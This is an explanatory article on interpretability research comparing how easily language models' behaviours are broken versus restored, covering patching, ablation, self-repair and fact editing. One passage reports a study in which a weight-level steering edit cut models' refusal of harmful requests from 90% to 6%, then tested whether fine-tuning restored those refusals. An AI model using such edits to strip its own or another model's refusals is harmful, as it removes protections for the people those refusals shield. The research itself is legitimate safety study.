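# Why inducing a failure in a neural network is easier than repairing it

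## What does it mean to break or repair a network's behaviour?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which are learned in training rather than written by a programmer, so nobody can simply read off why a model answers as it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of such networks and tries to connect them with what the networks do. Much of the work consists of editing something inside a network and observing the output. Edits that destroy a behaviour are common in this literature, while edits that restore one seem rarer.

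*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) asked eleven models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich. The researchers then switched off some of each model's attention heads, small parts of the network that carry information from one word to another. They searched for sets of heads whose loss made the text resemble the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury, and found one in 54 of 66 attempts. In Llama-2-13B-chat, switching off 101 of 1,600 heads turned a fluent story into "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me.", though the model still answered that it knew the story.

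To repair each damaged model, the researchers removed a direction in its internal state that separates aphasic from healthy speech. The text stopped looking aphasic in 53 of the 54 cases, but in 52 of those it became another kind of garbage, such as loops and stray brackets. Removing a random direction got rid of the aphasia almost as often, in 50 or 51 cases.

The claim that inducing a failure in a neural network is easier than repairing one generalises from results like these, but it is too loose to test as stated. The damaging edit here switched off heads and the repairing edit subtracted a direction, so the second was not the reverse of the first. Switching the heads back on would have been the exact reverse, but that restores the intact model by definition.

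### How a transformer builds its output

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers, at the position of each token. This running vector is the residual stream. The network's layers contain attention heads, which move information between positions, and MLP layers, which transform the vector at a single position. Each of these components reads from the stream and adds its output back to it, as Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The vector at the end is therefore a sum:

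final vector = starting vector of the token + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

From this vector, after a rescaling step, the model computes a score for every possible next token.

Deleting or replacing one term in the sum also changes later terms, because later components read the stream and respond to the edit. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw a comparison with zebra finches in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Briefly silencing a brain region involved in song disrupts the singing at once, but permanently destroying it causes a deficit from which the bird recovers. The effect of an edit therefore depends on both what the component was doing and how the rest of the system reacts to the change.

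### What each kind of edit changes

Activation patching uses two similar inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on both and stores its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. If the behaviour of interest is answering "Rome", the Colosseum run is the clean run and the Louvre run is the corrupted run. The researcher then repeats one of the runs with a chosen activation copied in from the other.

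Noising copies activations from the corrupted run into the clean run to test which ones are necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies activations from the clean run into the corrupted run to test which ones are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two are "not just symmetric mirrors of each other", because the results depend on whether components work jointly or can substitute for one another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that changing an output by editing a component does not show that the component was necessary, since other pathways might have had the same effect, and it recommends running both tests.

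Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, an average or an unrelated value. Steering adds a direction to the activations, or removes one, while the model runs. Neither changes the weights, so the model is the same as before once the researcher stops. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, changes the weights and so affects every later run. Unlearning is fine-tuning that aims to remove knowledge.

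| Edit | What it changes | How long the change lasts | Nearest thing to a reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | Activations, copied from the corrupted run | One run | Denoising |
| Ablation | The output of a component | One run | Restoration of the original output |
| Steering | Activations, along one direction | As long as someone applies it | A push the opposite way |
| Fine-tuning | Weights | All later runs | Further training, or a copy of the old weights |
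| Unlearning | Weights | All later runs | Relearning |

The line between activations and weights is thinner than the table suggests. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write both kinds of edit as one formula for a single step of the network:

new activation = (W + m₁ΔW) × old activation + (b + m₂Δb)

Here W is the weights of that step, b is a constant that the step adds, ΔW and Δb are the changes to them, and m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of those changes. A steering vector changes only b, so it adds the same shift for every input, while the shift from a change to W depends on the input. According to *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), the two are equivalent to a first approximation, which may fail when the changes are large. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) places them on a continuum from short-lived prompts, through temporary activation vectors, to fixed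 weights.

### Three jobs that go by the name of repair

When the repairer knows exactly what changed and still has the original values, complete reversal is trivial, so the informative experiments restore only a part. The aphasia study did this by restoring the healthy output of a single head while the damaged model read the prompt. For a typical ablation, this ended the aphasia for 83% of the heads, but a classifier labelled 80% of the resulting answers as garbage and only 13% as healthy speech. Restoring all the heads' outputs worked better. Among the 41 cases where the intact model's own answer had counted as healthy, it ended the aphasia in 40, and 22 of those 40 answers were healthy. This was still a partial reversal, because the heads stayed off while the model wrote its answer.

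Repair is a different job when the repairer does not know what caused the bad behaviour, or no longer has the original weights. *PRUNE* (2025), a paper on network repair, gives the example of a network that someone has attacked during training or in use. Any change that restores the good behaviour will do, even if it does not reverse the damage. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), Glass, Tucker and colleagues built a steering edit into the weights of five models, which cut the average rate at which the models refused harmful requests from 90% to 6%. Ordinary fine-tuning, on data in which about one example in a thousand was a refusal, raised the rate to 61% but reversed only 0.4% of the edit, on average. The behaviour had largely returned without the edit being undone, though this depended on the training. Under a separate reinforcement-learning set-up, the rate stayed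 at 7%.

Correcting a natural error, a mistake that the untouched model makes, is the hardest kind of repair to compare with breaking, because there may be no earlier state to restore in which the model got the case right. *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (2022) defines the task with two sets of examples. The repaired model must get a set of failure cases right, along with similar cases, and must keep its accuracy on a set of benchmark cases. These demands conflict because changing a single weight can alter a network's output on every input, as *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) notes, and repairing one error can undo an earlier repair.

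Some natural errors do come with a clean run. When a harmless rewording of a question flips a model's answer from right to wrong, the run on the original wording supplies working activations. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in 60 such cases per model, patching recovered the right answer in 43 cases in Llama-3-8B, 3 in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B. An error that one method fails to repair may still be repairable by another. In a separate component-level test on the same Qwen model, edits to MLP layers recovered 29 of the 60.

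Of the three jobs, only reversing a known change is the direct counterpart of breaking a network. Someone who breaks a network can choose where and how to do it and can stop at the first success, while someone correcting a natural error has to find a change that may not exist in any simple form. If corrections fail more often, that may be because the job is bigger, in which case the failures would be little evidence that networks are inherently hard to repair.

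### What "easier" can mean

One edit can be easier than another because it changes fewer components or token positions. Such counts mean little without a measure of how much the edit achieved. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it more impressive to recover 80% of a model's performance with 1% of its components than 90% with 10%. The counts also depend heavily on the target. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off one attention head was enough to make the model's Cinderella story look aphasic in some way, but making it resemble Broca's aphasia, a specific type with broken grammar, required switching off 578.

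"Easier" can also mean that the edit is smaller, either a weaker push along a direction in the network's activations or a smaller change to its weights. An edit's size is separate from the number of components it changes, since it can alter one attention head drastically or a thousand weights slightly.

For edits that involve training, the natural measure is how many examples or steps, or how much computing time, they take. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of adapting models and treats data efficiency and compute efficiency as separate criteria. It also includes reversibility as a criterion, and rates fine-tuning as hard to reverse. That rating applies to someone who has only the altered model, since anyone who kept a copy of the old weights can load them.

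The last meaning is less collateral damage. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses "drawdown" for the accuracy that a repaired network loses on cases unrelated to the repair. Researchers can measure the same loss after breaking a network, though they have less reason to do so when breaking it was the goal. In Pythia-6.9B, the one-head ablation left scores on unrelated exam questions unchanged, while the 578-head ablation lowered them sharply.

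These meanings can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of edits. A repair might need more positions than the damage did and still do less harm elsewhere, so anyone who claims that breaking is easier has to say by which measure.

### What a matched comparison needs

A fair test makes both edits at the same site, gives them the same budget, and holds them to equally strict standards of success. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*. They gave models the same multiple-choice question in two versions, one that asked for the answer and one that told the model to withhold it. Both prompts had the same number of tokens, so they could copy activations in either direction at the same layer and position. They started by assuming that if one small edit releases the answer, the matching edit should suppress it. They scored suppression of the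 right answer separately from production of a coherent refusal. Releasing an answer required edits at fewer positions than restoring a refusal. The procedure alone is unlikely to explain this difference, because in a control that replaced the order to withhold with an order to give the wrong option, the edits in their main model worked equally well in both directions.

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) shows the problem with comparing repairs of unmatched failures. It compares two classes of instruction that models had failed to follow, and finds that patching restored one class better than the other, by 8 to about 30 percentage points depending on model size. But one set of failures came from models that were reasoning step by step and the other from models that were not. The paper calls the result "not a symmetric head-to-head test", and the failures in one set may simply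 have been milder.

The criteria for success need the most scrutiny, because breaking is easier by definition if any loss of a behaviour counts as a break and only its full return counts as a repair. Xu and colleagues separate preference, a model's leaning towards some target, from utility, its ability to produce coherent text that fits the task. As they strengthened their edits, preference rose and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and fell from there. A behaviour can therefore disappear because either quantity has dropped, but it returns only when both are high enough.

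The aphasia experiment holds up better on this point than one might expect, because its search for damage also had a strict target. Twelve of the 66 searches failed because they produced garbage instead of aphasia. The other 54 succeeded, whereas at most one of 54 attempts to restore healthy speech did. Two things weaken this contrast. First, the classifier labelled even the intact model's answer as garbage in 13 of the 54 repair cases, so a perfect repair would have scored only 41. Second, the search effort was very different. The search for damage could use up to 15,000 generated answers to trim a single set of heads, whereas the healing edit reused a direction from a sweep of 64 settings meant for the opposite purpose of making an intact model sound aphasic.

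### Who decides what counts as damage

"Break" and "repair" also depend on which behaviour someone wants. Training can remove a model's refusals or its knowledge of dangerous subjects, but the first counts as damage to its safeguards and the second as repair. *PRUNE* explicitly presents unlearning as a form of network repair. Glass and colleagues studied whether a steering edit survives later training, so they score the return of refusals as a loss, though a developer worried about safety would see the same results as a recovery.

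Perhaps damage is easier than repair, or perhaps removing a behaviour is easier than building one, whether or not the behaviour is desirable. Most experiments cause damage by removing a behaviour, so their results fit both claims. Unlearning can distinguish them because the repair removes knowledge and the damage brings it back, which often takes surprisingly little training.

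## Why do noising and denoising find different components?

Activation patching allows a nearly matched comparison of breaking and repairing, because a researcher can make the same swap at the same place in either direction. Which direction finds more components depends on how the components combine and on how far each run starts from the point where the answer changes. Components that restore a behaviour are therefore not always scarcer than components whose loss destroys it, as they would be if repair were always harder than damage.

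### The two procedures

Take the Colosseum prompt as the clean run and the Louvre prompt as the corrupted one again. Once the researcher has stored the activations of both, noising takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt again.
2. At one chosen component, overwrite the activation with the one saved from the Louvre run.
3. Let all later components compute their outputs from the altered residual stream.
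4. Measure how far the answer has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".

In denoising, the researcher instead reruns the Louvre prompt, pastes in one activation from the Colosseum run, and measures how far the answer moves back towards "Rome". In an exploratory search, the researcher repeats this for every component.

Noising therefore tests only whether a component is necessary when everything else is clean, and denoising tests only whether it is sufficient when everything else starts out corrupted, so neither result implies the other. Both also depend on the choice of prompts. If both prompts are about a landmark, a component that only detects that topic has the same activation in both runs, so neither procedure will find it.

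### AND circuits and OR circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a made-up circuit of three components, in which A and B feed C and only C affects the output. If C needs both A and B, corrupting any of the three breaks the behaviour, so noising finds them all. Denoising finds only C, because restoring A or B alone leaves the other corrupted. If C needs only one of A and B, denoising finds all three components, because restoring either input is enough. Noising then finds only C, because corrupting one input leaves the other working.

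*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third type of gate, ADDER, whose inputs each contribute a separate amount.

| How C combines A and B | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Breaks the behaviour | No effect |
| OR | No effect | Restores the behaviour |
| ADDER | Removes A's share | Returns A's share |

Chen and colleagues used this pattern to sort the connections between components in GPT-2 small, an early language model. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. They tested the model on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which it should complete with "Mary". For AND gates, removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one, as the label predicts. The connections into an OR gate came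 almost exclusively from components with the same function, which suggests that these components were spares for one another. AND gates typically joined components with different functions.

A network made mostly of AND gates would be easier to break than to restore, so it would help to know which type of gate is more common. One of the researchers' search methods found nearly equal numbers of AND and OR connections, but this is weak evidence about the network because they had set the noising and denoising searches to return about the same number of connections. When two lists are the same length, the number of entries found only in the first always equals the number found only in the second.

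Redundancy also makes the results of a search unstable. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models and found that circuits with different connections carried out the same computation. When several routes can do the same job, a search that prunes connections one by one keeps some and drops others, and small differences in the input can change which ones it keeps.

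### The general case

AND and OR are the two extremes of a more general rule. Suppose that n components work in parallel and that the behaviour appears whenever at least k of them are clean. The clean run has n clean components. To break the behaviour, an experimenter must bring that number down to k − 1, and to restore it from full corruption, must raise the number from zero to k:

edits needed to break = n − (k − 1) = n − k + 1

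edits needed to restore = k

An AND gate has k = n and an OR gate has k = 1. With ten components, the counts are as follows.

| Clean components needed (k) | Edits to break | Edits to restore |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

Breaking takes fewer edits than repairing only when k is greater than (n + 1)/2, meaning that the behaviour needs more than about half of its components. When k is 8 and the output is all or nothing, searching one component at a time finds nothing in either direction. Noising one component leaves nine clean, which is still enough, and denoising one gives only one clean component, which is far too few.

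The counts of three and eight also have different starting points. Corrupting three of the ten components breaks the behaviour but leaves seven clean, so restoring any one of the three brings the behaviour back. The smallest effective damage therefore takes three edits to cause and one to reverse. Repair takes eight edits only when all ten components start out corrupted, as they always do in denoising.

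### The same hybrid from two directions

Noising any set of parallel components in the clean run produces the same hybrid state as denoising all the others in the corrupted run. For example, with ten components, noising 1, 2 and 3 in the clean run leaves 4 to 10 clean, and denoising 4 to 10 in the corrupted run leaves 1, 2 and 3 corrupted. The later layers receive the same inputs in both cases, so the output is the same. This holds only if the components include everything that differs between the runs, including whatever the residual stream carries past them.

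In the AND gate, the hybrid with A clean and B corrupted does not produce the behaviour. A researcher who reached this hybrid by noising B would conclude that B is necessary, while one who reached it by denoising A would conclude from the same observation that A is not sufficient.

With ten components, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 hybrids, counting the two unmixed runs. Testing them all would give the same results from either direction, but nobody does this in a large model. Changing one component at a time tests only the ten hybrids closest to the clean run (noising) or the ten closest to the corrupted run (denoising), and the two sets can behave very differently.

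### When one component feeds another

The identity fails when components work in sequence, because editing an early component changes what later ones compute. Heimersheim and Nanda's example is a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies the word "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer detects the two words together and raises the score of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words.

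Noising shows that the embeddings of both words (the vectors that represent them at the input), the head and the neuron are all necessary. Denoising the head alone doesn't restore "Prize", because the word "Peace" is still missing, and denoising the embedding of "Peace" alone fails because "Nobel" is missing. But denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", because its saved activation comes from a run in which the head and both words were clean, so it already includes their effects.

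Noising the head in the clean run and denoising everything except the head in the corrupted run give different results, even though the head is corrupted in both cases. When a researcher noises the head, the neuron recomputes its output from a corrupted input and "Prize" disappears. When the researcher denoises everything else, the neuron keeps its saved clean activation and "Prize" returns.

Breaking this circuit and restoring it each take a minimum of one edit, since everything passes through the neuron. One edit is enough for the repair only because the clean run has already computed the answer, so this repair is impossible without a clean run.

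### Measuring the gap in a real model

The difference between the two directions has an exact expression. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compare four runs: the clean run, the corrupted run, and the two hybrids in which a single component M has been swapped. If Y is the score for the correct behaviour, then:

noising effect = Y(clean) − Y(clean, with M corrupted)

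denoising effect = Y(corrupted, with M clean) − Y(corrupted)

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

The interaction measures how much M's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. If the score is 1 when the behaviour is present and 0 when it is absent, an input to an AND gate has a noising effect of 1 and a denoising effect of 0, so its interaction is +1. An input to an OR gate has an interaction of −1, and an input to an ADDER gate has an interaction of 0.

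They also prove a limit on its size:

|interaction| ≤ (change in M) × (change in what bypasses M) × (greatest curvature of the later computation)

Here, "changes" means the differences between the clean and corrupted runs, and "curvature" means how far the later layers' response is from linear. The gap between noising and denoising is zero if that response is linear, and it tends to be small when the two prompts are very similar.

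Tests on GPT-2 small fit this. The researchers ranked all attention heads by noising effect and by denoising effect, then correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task whose prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. It was 0.509 on the Mary and John task, with prompts that replaced the names so that none was repeated. In larger versions of GPT-2, the correlation fell to 0.15 on that task and to 0.10 on a task about comparing numbers.

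Noising and denoising each missed a different part of the circuit for the Mary and John task. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 under noising, but eight of them fell outside that group under denoising because they achieve little unless later heads also work. Noising underrated some of the heads that write the answer. Restoring one such head's clean activation in the corrupted run raised the score of the right name relative to the wrong one by 2.575, while corrupting that head in the clean run lowered the relative score by only 0.294.

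Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that backup heads that compensate when the main ones fail, a form of self-repair, explain less of the difference between the components found by noising and denoising than one might expect. Of the four backup heads that most resemble the main ones, three had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were working.

Their results also show a case where the k-of-n rule fails, because the rule assumes that no clean component does harm. Corrupting the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the score by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other heads help while the circuit works but push towards the wrong name once it has failed, so corrupting them as well recovers some of the lost score.

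### Patching against ablation

The comparison changes again if the experimenter removes a component's contribution instead of swapping it. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, analyses a simplified network in which several carriers, such as attention heads or MLP layers, each add a term to a score:

score(x) = offset + β₁α₁(x) + β₂α₂(x) + …

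Here αᵢ(x) is how strongly carrier i responds to input x, and βᵢ is the weight its response has in the decision. The network gives one answer if the score is positive and another if it is negative. Take two inputs, A with a positive score and B with a negative one. The theorem gives the effect on B's score of two edits:

patching carrier i from A into B: βᵢ(αᵢ(A) − αᵢ(B))

ablating carrier i on B: −βᵢαᵢ(B)

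The proof follows by substitution, since patching replaces αᵢ(B) with αᵢ(A) and ablation replaces it with zero. Patching therefore measures the difference in the carrier's level between the two inputs, while ablation measures its level on B. Neither effect bounds the other. A carrier that contributes −5 to the score on both inputs has a patching effect of zero and an ablation effect of 5. The carriers in the first row below show the opposite pattern.

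The table covers two cases with two carriers, β = 1 and no offset. It shows the score after an edit to one carrier, with the resulting answer in brackets.

| Carriers on A | Carriers on B | Score on A | Score on B | Patch A's value into B | Patch B's value into A | Ablate one on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | −1, −1 | 6 | −2 | 2 (flips to A) | 2 (stays A) | −1 (stays B) |
| 1, 1 | −3, −3 | 2 | −6 | −2 (stays B) | −2 (flips to B) | −3 (stays B) |

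In the first case, patching either carrier flips B, but ablating either one changes nothing. Each carrier therefore looks decisive in one experiment and dispensable in the other. The network contains no backup mechanism or hidden complexity, even though these results seem to contradict each other.

Suppose that A's answer is the desired behaviour. Breaking it is easier than repairing it in the second case, where one patch breaks it on A but no single patch restores it on B. In the first case, one patch restores it and none breaks it. Yet the network adds up its carriers in the same way in both cases, and every patch moves the score by exactly 4. The cases differ only in how far each input's score starts from zero. The same sum behaves like an OR gate when the desired answer has the larger margin and like an AND gate when it has the smaller one. A finding that one edit breaks a behaviour while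 the reverse edit fails to restore it may therefore reflect only the margins of the chosen inputs. The asymmetry also depends on the metric, since it disappears if one records the score instead of the answer.

Real networks depart from this model because removing one carrier also changes what later carriers add. Khemais derives the resulting error for a head and the MLP in its own layer. When only the head is removed, the error is:

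interaction = MLP output without the head's contribution − MLP output with it

If only the MLP is removed, this error is zero, because the head comes earlier and does not notice.

Khemais tested the theory on small transformers trained to look up values in a short list. A marker in the prompt indicated whether the key was the real one or a scrambled version that the network had to decode first. In one network, patching a single MLP layer flipped the answer in 85% of cases. With the corresponding directions ablated from that layer's weights, the network still answered 57% of the affected type of question correctly. Patching the layer was therefore sufficient to flip the answer in most cases, even though the network could often answer correctly without the ablated directions.

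In another network, ablating one attention head made the network treat real keys as scrambled in 93% of the test cases. Also ablating the MLP in the same layer repaired this damage, returning accuracy on real keys to 99.7%, but the network then treated scrambled keys as real 97.7% of the time.

The theory did less well as a practical guide. Across 14 combinations of ablated carriers, the size of the interaction seemed to separate the cases where the simple model predicted the network's behaviour from those where it failed, with a gap between the two groups. Khemais turned that gap into a threshold rule and tested it on all 39 possible combinations, 25 of them new. Nine broke the rule, and seven fell inside the gap. Khemais withdraws the threshold but keeps a weaker claim, that the model's predictions get worse as the interaction grows (a rank correlation of −0.83). The correlation was −0.90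 on a second task, where Khemais had to loosen the definition of a carrier to get enough combinations. The theorem is simple arithmetic and holds wherever contributions are additive, but nobody can yet use the size of the interaction to tell in advance whether a given network is close enough to additive.

### Does restoring a fact show where to edit it?

The best-known use of denoising is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where a model stores facts. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is "Seattle". For the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle". They then restored one internal state at a time and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

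Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately at that token, the MLP outputs recovered far more than the attention outputs. They inferred that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about the subject. To test this, they built ROME, a method that changes the weights of a single MLP layer so that its response to one subject encodes a new fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. The method changes the layer's other responses as little as possible. It worked well, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found the right place.

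Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They took 652 facts known to the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J and compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where restoration works best. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

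ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other editing methods and other measures of success, so the lack of variation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The Nobel circuit suggests another reason. A restored state contains the results of all upstream computation, so a large restoration effect shows that the information passes through a location, but not that the weights there produce it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Weight Patching* and propose swapping weights instead of activations. They copied the weights of individual components from a model trained to follow instructions into a counterpart without that training, and measured how much of an internal instruction-following signal this restored. The signal's likely sources were in shallow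 layers, while heads in the middle layers collected and routed what those sources produced.

The edits that Hase and colleagues studied also differed from tracing in their goal, which was to replace a true fact with a false one. When the researchers instead required edits to produce the right answer despite noise added to the subject, as restoration does in tracing, tracing effects were related to editing success. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from the tracing results.

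Later work has mostly treated tracing as a rough guide. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on how the prompt was worded. On synthetic data, *Behemoth* (2026) found that patching pointed to the layer where ROME worked best but partly missed the last layers, where fine-tuning did the least harm to accuracy. In *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), a method for removing knowledge, tracing effects peaked in early layers, but editing those layers significantly damaged the models' general abilities. For two Llama models, the researchers therefore edited middle layers instead.

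In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) applied both techniques to models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The layers where restoration worked overlapped with the best layers to edit but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose where to edit by trying the edits and measuring the results.

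## Does putting a removed component back undo the damage?

Restoring everything an ablation removed undoes most of the damage, but restoring only one piece often causes a different failure. The amount of damage depends on what the experimenter replaces the component with and on how the rest of the network responds.

### Three ways to remove a component

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation with its output on an unrelated input. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) warns that any of these can create a combination of activations that no input could produce. The network was not trained on such states, so a strange output does not necessarily show what the component does.

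A component may never output exactly zero, and its average output may not match its output on any real text. A resampled output comes from real text, but a different one, so it can conflict with the rest of the residual stream. Resampling also makes results noisy, because the effect varies with the replacement text.

Zero ablation has a further side effect through LayerNorm, the rescaling step before the model scores possible next tokens. LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the length of the vector. A useful head often pushes in the same direction as other components, so removing it shortens the vector. S then falls to a smaller value S′, and the network amplifies everything that remains. For a head with no later layers after it, Rushing and Nanda derive:

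change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's own contribution

Suppose the right token has a score of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so removing the head lowers the score by only 0.21. This is less than half the expected drop of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output.

For the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, this ratio was above 1 on every token under zero ablation, on 98.75% under mean ablation and on 90.66% under resample ablation. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been helping.

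### How much damage a network absorbs

The best-known evidence that networks resist damage comes from *The Hydra Effect* (2023) by McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues. They gave a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They removed one layer at a time by resample ablation and measured how much each remaining layer's output directly added to the score of the model's top answer.

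When an attention layer in the middle of the network was removed, later layers made up about 70% of the lost score. Part of this came from a later attention layer that began to contribute more. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred answer's score but lowered it less once the attention layer was gone. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the compensation was not learned from training with missing parts.

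Rushing and Nanda extended this to single attention heads, several model families and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's own contribution. If a head contributed 0.5 and removing it lowered the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network made up the other 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied so much from token to token that Rushing and Nanda doubted it had a single explanation. On some tokens the network overcompensated, so removing the head raised the score.

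"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found two partial causes of self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a removed attention head. By the paper's rough estimate, LayerNorm accounted for about 30% of the effect. A small number of neurons also contributed, because they had been cancelling part of the head's output and cancelled less of it once the head was gone. For one head in Llama-7B, the most important of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer compensated for 10% of the head's contribution in over 40% of cases.

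### Repair or a released counterweight?

The cancelling neurons suggest that "self-repair" may be a misleading name. Suppose a head adds 10 to a score and a later neuron, which reads the head's output, subtracts 7, for a net gain of 3. If an experimenter removes the head, the neuron no longer subtracts 7, so the score falls by only 3. Anyone who expected a loss of 10 would record 70% self-repair, although the network has repaired nothing.

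Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this explains self-repair in general. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found that one or two neurons in each model carried just over half of the verdict. Instead of only deleting these core neurons, they set them to a series of values and expressed each value as a dose:

dose = 2(m − v) / Δ

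Here v is the value the experimenter imposes on the neuron. Each statement has a partner with the opposite verdict. The midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements is m, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the original statement. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes its true-or-false signal, and −1 gives it the activation it has on the partner.

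On this scale, the damage from deleting a neuron depends on the statement and on the value that replaces the neuron's activation. If a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, then m is 4. For the true statement, Δ is −2, and setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −4, far beyond the value that signals "false". For the false statement, Δ is +2 and the dose is +4, which exaggerates the correct signal instead of removing it. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but the dose can be far from 0 when the two activations are similar, because Δ is then small. Under resample ablation, the dose depends on which text supplies the replacement activation.

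Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later parts of the network responded:

contribution to the verdict = constant + γ × dose

A part with a negative γ is a counterweight, meaning that it supports the verdict less, or opposes it more, as the core's signal gets stronger. Of the 81 later neurons and similar units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at the half doses with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. These units responded in proportion to the core's signal, whereas a true backup would stay flat until the core failed and then switch on.

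McGrath and colleagues had described two responses: late layers stop opposing the answer, and an attention layer takes over. In the dose account, a single counterweight can do both. As the researchers lowered the dose, one unit in Gemma-2-9B went from reducing the verdict's score by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9. The noise that Rushing and Nanda saw could arise partly because each ablation gave each prompt a different dose.

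Where the response is linear, restoring half of the core's signal recovers as much as removing half of it lost. This mechanism therefore makes neither damage nor repair easier than the other, which removes one reason to think that networks are good at repairing themselves.

The evidence for this account comes mainly from one task with one-word answers, and from units the researchers chose because their weights promote or suppress words about truth. The linear relationship holds only for doses between −1 and +1, and zero ablation can fall well outside that range. In GPT-2 small, on the Mary and John task, seven of the ten heads that the method could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

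Other work on backups fits the account only in part. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small look unimportant when ablated singly but important once the main heads are gone. That pattern fits a released counterweight and a backup that switches on equally well, because removing the main heads tests only one level of damage. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one by one. Over the ten steps, the heads that suppress copying almost completely stopped suppressing it while the backup response grew, which looks more like a graded release. But hiding the retrieval heads' output only from selected backup heads did not reproduce the backup response, so those heads were not simply reacting to a missing direct input.

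### Recovery from a damaged input

Models can also recover when the damage is in their input. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers on intact number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then blanked or replaced some of the numbers. The models often still predicted the right continuation, although they had not been trained on damaged sequences. This differs from recovery after ablation because every component still works and the model may still be able to infer the rule from the remaining numbers.

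Garg and Beck copied clean activations into the damaged run to see where the damage mattered. At the first layer, a patch at a damaged position had about 20 times the effect of one at an undamaged position. A few layers later, patches at the damaged positions did almost nothing, because the relevant information had moved to other positions. By the late layers, nearly all the effect came from patching the position where the model makes its prediction. A repair can therefore fail because it comes too late in the network, even if it restores exactly the activation that the damage changed.

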